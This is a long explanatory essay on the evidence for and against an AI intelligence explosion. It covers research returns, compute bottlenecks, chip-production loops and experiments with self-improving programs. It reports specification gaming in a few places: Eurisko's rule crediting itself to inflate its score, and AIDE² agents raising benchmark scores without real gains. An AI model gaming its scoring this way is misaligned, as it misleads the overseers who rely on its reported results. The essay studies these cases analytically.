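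The two men also disagree about the future. Naam doubts that the loop would sustain itself even if AI did all the research. He thinks economists assume too much about what extra AI researchers would contribute. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam cites another 2026 paper, by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, which means researchers would help one another more than they duplicate each other's work.

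Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents point to much smaller gains. If research output rose only with the logarithm of the number of agents, each doubling of the AI workforce would add the same amount of research. But each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last, so the loop would eventually slow down, however well it started. A simple power law fitted to OpenAI's two figures is almost as discouraging. Its exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments takes about a thousand times as many tokens. Using this exponent in Tadepalli's model would reduce efficiency returns to about 0.1.

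This is probably the strongest objection to using estimates of r from human research, though the evidence behind it is indirect. Token use is a poor measure of the number of researchers, since a model can use more tokens by thinking longer about the same problem. A shortage of chips, rather than of useful ideas, may also have limited the number of experiments. And large teams of agents can sometimes solve very hard problems. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. As Naam says, this doesn't show how much the last few thousand agents added.

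Other economists share his pessimism. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, with each unit of progress requiring more resources than the last. By itself, this is weak evidence against an explosion, because the models that allow one already assume that ideas get harder to find.

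Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide research budgets between staff and the various uses of chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The ideal but expensive experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

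## Evidence on whether computing power would hold the process back

A company trying to start an intelligence explosion with the chips it already owned would need them to run AI researchers, run those researchers' experiments and train the next model. The simplest economic models include only the first of these uses, which takes less computing power as software improves.

More efficient software may not reduce the computing power needed for experiments as it does for running AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, each a training run close to the size of its best model. Better algorithms make the experimental models more capable, but they do the same for the best model, so a test at close to full size still takes as many chips as before. Doubling software efficiency therefore gives the laboratory twice as many AI researchers but still only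 ten experiments a month. If progress depends on the results of those experiments, the extra researchers add little, and research slows as ideas get harder to find.

The final training run also sets a minimum time between model generations, which extra labour may not shorten. A discovery about training helps the AI researchers only once the laboratory has trained a new model with it. If that run takes most of the chips for three months, a million AI researchers can't make it finish sooner unless they find a way to train a good enough model with less computing.

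AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about a quarter of its 2024 computing budget on running models, and thinks the share is now about half or higher. A company could move those chips to research if it were willing to lose the revenue. Patel also says laboratories' computing power roughly triples each year, so a test that holds the number of chips fixed is stricter than the conditions real companies face.

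### What four companies spent on people and chips

A fixed stock of chips matters much less if researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can do this. Their σ is the elasticity of substitution between research computing and research labour, whereas Tadepalli's σ was the elasticity between the different tasks that make up research.

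In their model, if σ is above 1, chips don't hold the process back in the long run, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for half of research spending, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Software could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as it improved. But in that case a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

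They collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 are from DeepMind. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. They then looked at how the mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

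One version of the model uses computing power itself as the input to research, and the other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
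| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions therefore suggest opposite answers to whether an explosion could get past a shortage of chips.

The results differ because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of computing itself, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more computing that its share of their spending rose, which is how buyers behave when one input can easily replace another. The other version uses the price of a single frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. On that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers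 do when they have no good substitute.

Whitfill and Wu say their checks leave the results qualitatively similar. This is true of the frontier-experiments version, but in the other version, changing how they calculate the price of computing lowers σ to 0.89. That is below their model's threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

The frontier-experiments version has a more serious problem. No company publishes how much computing it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

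Companies in those years were adding chips faster than people, so even perfect records would show only what happens when computing replaces labour. An explosion with fixed chips would need labour to replace computing, on a scale that no company has come near. The model assumes that σ stays the same throughout.

### How much a σ below 1 would matter

The threshold at 1 is less of a cliff than the model makes it look. Suppose that computing and labour each account for half of research spending, and that the AI workforce then grows while computing for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu's equation gives these increases in research effort:

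| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 7.2 times | About 270 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

With a σ of 0.89, an explosion would eventually slow down, but research effort could rise more than a hundredfold first. If σ were near zero, AI labour alone would produce almost no acceleration. The laboratory would still progress as it bought more chips, but only about as fast as those chips allowed.

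### Getting more out of each experiment

People who expect σ to be fairly high argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they have better ideas, choose the most informative tests and design them more carefully. Better researchers can also test an idea on a small model and predict how it would work in a large one. If a test at a thousandth of full size is enough, the chips needed for one full-sized experiment could run a thousand small ones.

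Learning from small tests could set off a large burst of progress. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion in their model, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, so that a test at a thousandth of full size was enough this year and one at a ten-thousandth was enough next year. That doesn't seem impossible, but nobody knows how small the tests could get.

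Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at something like full size. Scaling rules for language models are a good example. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, but these put too little into data. DeepMind researchers corrected them in 2022 with what became known as Chinchilla scaling, which increases both in equal proportion. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests. At those sizes the two sets of rules perform about equally well, so the mistake only became significant in much larger models.

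Some methods may barely work in small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the model almost never succeeds, there is little to strengthen. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. But if small models do have this problem, a laboratory that relied on tiny experiments might have rejected reinforcement learning, one of the most important methods of recent years.

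### Algorithms that need large computers

The same problem affects estimates of r, because they depend on how quickly algorithms have improved. One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

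The researchers began with a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind present language models. They removed or replaced its modern components one at a time and measured how much more computing it then took to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements made the modern network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so it is difficult to work out the combined effect of even small improvements from their separate gains.

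Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at the amounts of computing researchers used in 2017.

Altogether, the algorithmic changes could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switches to Transformers and to Chinchilla scaling, both of which help more as training runs get larger. Much of the apparent year-after-year improvement in the best models' algorithms therefore came from using the same two ideas on more and more chips. However, the largest Transformers in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from far smaller ones.

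Forethought used an earlier version of the paper to work out how much efficiency would have risen between 2017 and 2025 if computing had been held fixed at 10¹⁸ operations per training run. It would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the smaller gain would still have come from the Transformer. Halving the growth rate of efficiency also halves r, so even the highest central estimate that Tadepalli collected, 1.89 for language models, would fall just below 1.

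In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that the real correction is much smaller, because AI companies probably compare their new algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, not with a design from 2012. Training runs don't grow very much in that time, so their growth can't inflate the result by much.

He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might be just 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, and that is the relevant figure for an explosion with fixed chips.

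Davidson calls an effect of this kind small, but it could still change the conclusion. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. He sensibly proposes that companies train their new algorithms with last year's amount of computing and publish the result.

Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may allow new kinds of algorithms that nobody can find or use at present sizes. A company that tried to start an explosion with runs of 10³² operations might have many more improvements available than one with runs of 10²⁷. In that case, past progress at a fixed scale would be a poor guide to either attempt, and starting an explosion could become feasible just because somebody had built enough chips.

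### Does the final training run set the limit?

Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, the company has clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

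This suggests that the final training run is a weaker limit than many people had assumed. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is also no longer the only way to make large gains. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. o1's advantage came largely from reinforcement learning.

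Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further reinforcement learning. If so, a laboratory could complete several cycles of AI self-improvement without a new pretraining run. Reinforcement learning also needs computing power, though, so this would shorten the wait for each new model but not remove it.

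Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can train a model with little computing power after using a great deal of it on experiments to find out how. The 10²⁶ figure covers the training of particular models, not the failed ideas and trial runs that came before. Kaplan's statement about that figure is good evidence that giant final runs are not essential to rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether that progress would continue if computing power for experiments were frozen.

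Evidence from inside Anthropic has the same gap. METR studied the company's internal data and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of its recent acceleration, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of how companies divide their computing power, which would help.

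### Testing it directly

The most direct test would be the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues want. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run such trials to measure σ.

A simple version could use teams of AI agents that all start from the same code and try to reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Some teams would get a baseline number of agents and chips, some ten times the agents, some ten times the chips for experiments, and some ten times both. Assigning teams at random would remove a serious weakness of the company data, which is that firms may have bought more chips because they believed larger models would be better.

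If σ is 0.1, the teams with ten times the agents would gain almost nothing from them without more chips. If it is 2.58, research effort would rise 4.6-fold with the chips unchanged. A small trial could distinguish those two cases, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing a σ of 1 from one of 0.89, since the expected increases are 3.2-fold and 2.9-fold. The trial would also have to distinguish a shortage of chips from agents duplicating one another's work, and the teams with ten times as many agents and chips would help with that.

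The organisers would be tempted to save money by using small models, which would bring back the problem that Gundlach and colleagues found. Agents might be able to improve a tiny model with few chips but still need enormous experiments to improve a frontier model. A convincing trial would have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes to test whether σ falls as the models grow.

### Using AI to make more chips

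A shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle if AI could help make more. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that do this. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. Either could add to the software loop and keep an explosion going when software alone would not.

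| Loop | What AI would have to take over | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | The intellectual work of chip designers, chip manufacturers and the firms that make their machines | Many months to produce a useful stock of new chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running the factories | Years to build a new factory |

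A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to a company with a huge number of old ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from them has been doubling about every 12 months. A company could have enough new chips for a frontier training run sooner if it devoted a larger share of them to that run. AI might also find faster ways to build factories.

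They expect AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is done entirely on computers and the companies can record how their own staff do it. By contrast, much of the knowledge behind chip-making passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and testing a new manufacturing process means making something physical. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

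Once AI had taken over the work, however, the slower loops might be more likely to sustain themselves. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These figures are judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The case that chip technology could support an explosion uses the same history that Thorstad uses to argue against one. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. So returns were far above the threshold of 1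 even though ideas got much harder to find. AI labour alone would probably achieve less, because those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and chips are now closer to their physical limits.

If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth in chip production accelerate, unless raw materials became scarce faster than better methods could compensate.

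An AI company could try to start the software loop by itself. To start the chip-technology loop, it would need either the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese chip manufacturer) and ASML (the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines), or AI that could learn their methods without their help. The chip-production loop would involve a much larger part of the industrial economy. Davidson and colleagues think countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, would be more likely to play a large part in it.

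## Programs built to improve themselves

Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to start small versions of the feedback loop by writing programs that rewrite parts of themselves. These programs don't need a new training run for every round, so researchers can watch dozens of rounds in a week or two. How much researchers can learn from them about an intelligence explosion depends on what each program could and couldn't change, whether it became better at improving itself, and why it stopped.

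### Eurisko

In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that explored mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of anything interesting. It started with simple ideas about sets and rediscovered prime numbers, but then made few further discoveries. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets were little help with numbers, so the program would have to find new rules as it went along.

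He built Eurisko to do this. It stored each rule of thumb as a record, with separate fields for when to use the rule, what to do, and how valuable the rule had proved. Rules could then alter other rules or themselves, and Eurisko kept the versions that led to good results.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*. Its fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new design. But Lenat had checked the program's work every morning, discarding bad ideas and encouraging good ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

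Some of the new rules exploited the scoring system. One received almost the highest possible value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

Eurisko found useful new rules, but it didn't get steadily better at finding them. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why. AM had stored mathematical ideas as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to one idea often produced another meaningful one. Rules of thumb needed longer programs, and small changes usually broke them. Eurisko's separate fields helped, but a person had to design suitable fields for each new subject. Lenat decided the program also lacked common sense, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

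### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter method in 2003. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The programmer gives the machine a score to maximise and a set of axioms describing the computer, the outside world and the machine's own starting code. One part of the machine works on its task while another goes through possible proofs one after another. The search is for a proof that switching to some new program immediately would bring a higher expected score than continuing to search. If the machine finds one, it switches.

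In theory, this method can replace every part of the program, including the proof search. A proof in favour of switching now has to account for the chance that continuing the search would find an even better program later. Schmidhuber showed that every switch is therefore the best one available, given the axioms.

In practice, the search is far too slow. If each step of a proof can continue in ten ways, there are 10⁵⁰ candidates for a 50-step proof. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe to finish.

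A faster search would not be enough, because the axioms are also missing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. Even a new tool for running tests may not help such an agent, because its effect depends on the task and on how developers trained the underlying model. The same tool could confuse the agent in a different setting, and nobody can write axioms from which to prove that it won't. Gödel's work also implies that some true statements have no proof, and these could include statements that a particular rewrite would help.

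A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps running its original code. Schmidhuber's guarantee covers how good a switch will be, but not how long the first one will take. So this method for unlimited self-improvement, published 23 years ago, has practically no chance of working.

### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

Even unlimited computing power would leave a problem that follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The machine can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee:

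if the successor proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

Under Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A machine whose successor reasons in the same system can therefore prove that the successor's safety proofs are reliable only for actions it can already prove safe itself, and can't prove that they are reliable in general.

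The extreme case where P is "0 = 1" shows why. The system can prove that 0 does not equal 1, so the guarantee would imply that no proof of "0 = 1" exists. The system would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel had shown no consistent system of this kind can do.

The machine can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. For instance, if it uses ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom stating that everything arithmetic proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses arithmetic alone. But that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't approve another machine like itself. A machine that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that everything provable from the axioms before it is true, runs out of them after ten generations.

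Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The next year, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that a careless way round it causes a different failure. If every version of a machine can trust all later versions, each puts off some important task because it can prove that a later one will do it, and so the task is never done.

The obstacle is serious for anyone who wants to prove that self-improvement will remain safe through many generations, but it does much less to prevent self-improvement itself. An AI company can test a new model and use it if it performs well, without proving that its reasoning is sound, just as companies hire employees without such a proof.

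### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in May 2025, is designed to improve itself. It begins with a simple coding agent made of a language model and the software around it, often called a scaffold or harness. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are most likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.

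After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included editing a few lines instead of a whole file, and trying a problem several times before choosing the best solution. The archive mattered because the line of agents that led to the best one twice got worse before improving.

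The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run. The agents also couldn't change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. The gains carried over when the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original agent solving 19% of the problems and the improved one 59.5%.

Some evidence suggests that the agents became better at improving themselves. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. Progress went further in the full system, where improved agents made the later changes. This is a feedback loop, but it works only because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task.

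The SWE-bench run ended at the 80-round limit the researchers had set. It had taken about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. Their best agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best private ones.

Testing takes the most resources in such a system, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) says the main bottleneck in self-improvement is how little information tests provide for the resources they use. Test scores can also be misleading, because a version that does badly now may have excellent descendants. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley–Gödel Machine addresses this by judging each agent by the whole branch of versions descended from it. *Evaluation-Free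 Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tries doing without tests of the candidates. Agents instead read the modified code and combine the changes that look compatible.

### Reaching the training of models

Ord pointed out that gains from better software around a model probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but its designers left this for later because training is expensive.

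Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that partly improves itself. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One of the system's discoveries made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Another recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling work better.

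AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has helped to train them by speeding up a piece of the training code. The saving was only 1%, which equals about four days of ordinary progress if the training compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months. That code probably took only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its AI chips, and that one circuit the system designed was going into the next generation. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Using AI to design AI chips is a working example of the chip-technology loop, but Google has not published an estimate of how much these gains together speed up the next round of research.

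People still choose AlphaEvolve's problems and decide how to score the answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Answers are easy to score when the aim is to make code run faster without changing its output, but much harder to score when the aim is to find a promising direction for AI research.

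In March 2026 Karpathy tried something similar on a much smaller scale. His program, autoresearch, has an AI agent work on training a small language model. The agent changes the training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and starts again. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

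*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours and that the agent found mistakes Karpathy had missed. The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully. The agent could edit only one file and couldn't change the data preparation or the evaluation. Kahn points out that the agent didn't improve itself, because the model it was training was much smaller and simpler than the one doing the research.

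Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy replied that the older methods were useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He expects every leading laboratory to use swarms of such agents, trying ideas on small models and then testing the best ones on larger models. He admits that this will be far more complicated than his 630 lines of code, but calls it "just engineering". That seems too confident, because some small-scale results carry over poorly to large models.

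### Improving the improver

A program can improve repeatedly without getting better at improving itself. Suppose a fixed improver adds 5 points to a program's score in every round. After 20 rounds, the score has risen by 100 points, but progress is no faster than at the start. If the improver becomes 10% more effective after each round, the total gain is 286 points, and progress is accelerating. As in the economic models, the acceleration lasts only while the improver gets better faster than further improvements get harder to find.

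In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the part of a system that makes improvements itself improved. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure written by people determined what each agent worked on. A hyperagent combines a program that does tasks with one that makes changes, and it can rewrite both.

The researchers first ran the system on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing the reward signals used to train a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting programs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the program that makes changes, so that it could no longer improve, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

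| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The program that does tasks | 0.10 |
| The program that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

So nearly all the benefit came from a better improver, which had learned to record how well each version performed and to keep notes on what had worked and what to try next. The same test with agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain. Those agents had become good at their original tasks but no better at improving programs in general.

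This is the clearest evidence so far that a program can improve its own improver, but the figures overstate the effect. The original grader scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format accounts for some of the gain. The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, systems that started with the experienced improver scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced improver made faster progress at first, but it may not have got further in the end.

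The language model stayed fixed in these experiments too, and so did the tasks and the evaluation method. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The ignition test

In September 2026 the company Weco AI tested whether an improved AI research agent was better at improving itself than the agent that had produced it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that rewrites the software around a research agent. It tests each new version with the same budget on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms, and keeps the version only if it beats the best one so far on data the agent hasn't seen.

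In eight days without human help, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The new agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks not used in the selection, including one about weather forecasting. Its changes included a better way of deciding which ideas to pursue and much shorter notes on what it had already tried.

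It was also less likely to cheat. In a test on code for AI chips, the rate at which agents raised their scores without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%. In another case, the system repaired a faulty scoring program instead of exploiting it. This contrast with Eurisko is encouraging, though Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes reduced the cheating.

However, the engineers' agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so the agents that AIDE² discovered took no part in improving themselves during this run. The researchers therefore ran a separate comparison, which they call the ignition test. They let the best agent from the first 50 steps drive the improvement process for another 50 steps. They also let the engineers' agent do this from the same starting point, and ran each version three times.

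The discovered agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and the engineers' agent with 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, which could mean it improved faster. But results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive, and they say more runs would be too expensive.

This is the right kind of test for an intelligence explosion because it measures whether the output of one round makes the next round more productive. A single pass wouldn't be enough, because each new agent would have to run the process better than the last, and by enough to make up for the easy improvements already having been made. It would also help to repeat the test with an agent that can retrain its own model.

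### Has any program shown open-ended self-improvement?

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI architecture had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He wrote that every attempt had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.

The part about one or two cycles was already wrong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept finding better agents over 80 rounds. AIDE² later accepted its seventh improvement at step 85. It ran for eight days without people making the decisions, so its improvement was both autonomous and fairly sustained. The claim still holds for "open-ended" improvement, because none of these programs could change more than part of the process.

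| Could the program change… | Darwin Gödel Machine | Autoresearch | AIDE² | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the language model it runs on? | No | No | No | No |
| its own software? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| the program that proposes changes? | Partly | No | Not in the main run | Yes |
| the rule for choosing which version to build on? | No | No | No | Only in early trials |
| the tests it has to pass? | No | No | No | No |

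One reason El Louadi gives for doubt is that people define what such programs can search for, how they can change and what counts as success. Most of that is still true, although hyperagents can now alter how they make changes. But people chose these limits partly to save money and keep the experiments safe, so they are weak evidence about what would happen without them. Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI system repeatedly designs and trains its own successor at the scale of the best models.

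His other evidence is less convincing. He notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also says that no model had invented a new architecture. AlphaEvolve had by then improved Gemini's training by making a piece of code faster, though that is a much smaller achievement.

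*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a more precise reason to expect a plateau. It argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes a program can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. This fits Eurisko well, which needed a person to open up each new subject. Improvement in present coding agents levels off, but so did the work of human programmers before they had AI tools. The data therefore can't show that a fixed set of changes is the cause.

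### A threshold of self-reference

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offered a more ambitious explanation in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They suggest that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can form and use a complete enough model of itself. Below this threshold, they expect errors to build up and progress to stall.

The idea comes from John von Neumann, who wondered in the late 1940s why machines make things simpler than themselves while living things can evolve into more complex forms. He designed an imaginary machine that carries a blueprint of itself. One part copies the blueprint, another follows it to build a new machine, and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine. Because the machine both follows the blueprint and copies it, the blueprint doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain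 another, and so on forever. Von Neumann thought that machines below some critical size could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make equally or more complex ones.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), its own transformed version. A programmer can therefore always write a program that uses its own complete code.

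Jiang Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited time, scores the result and produces a modified version of the program. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program applies this procedure to itself. Running the modified version produces another, and so on.

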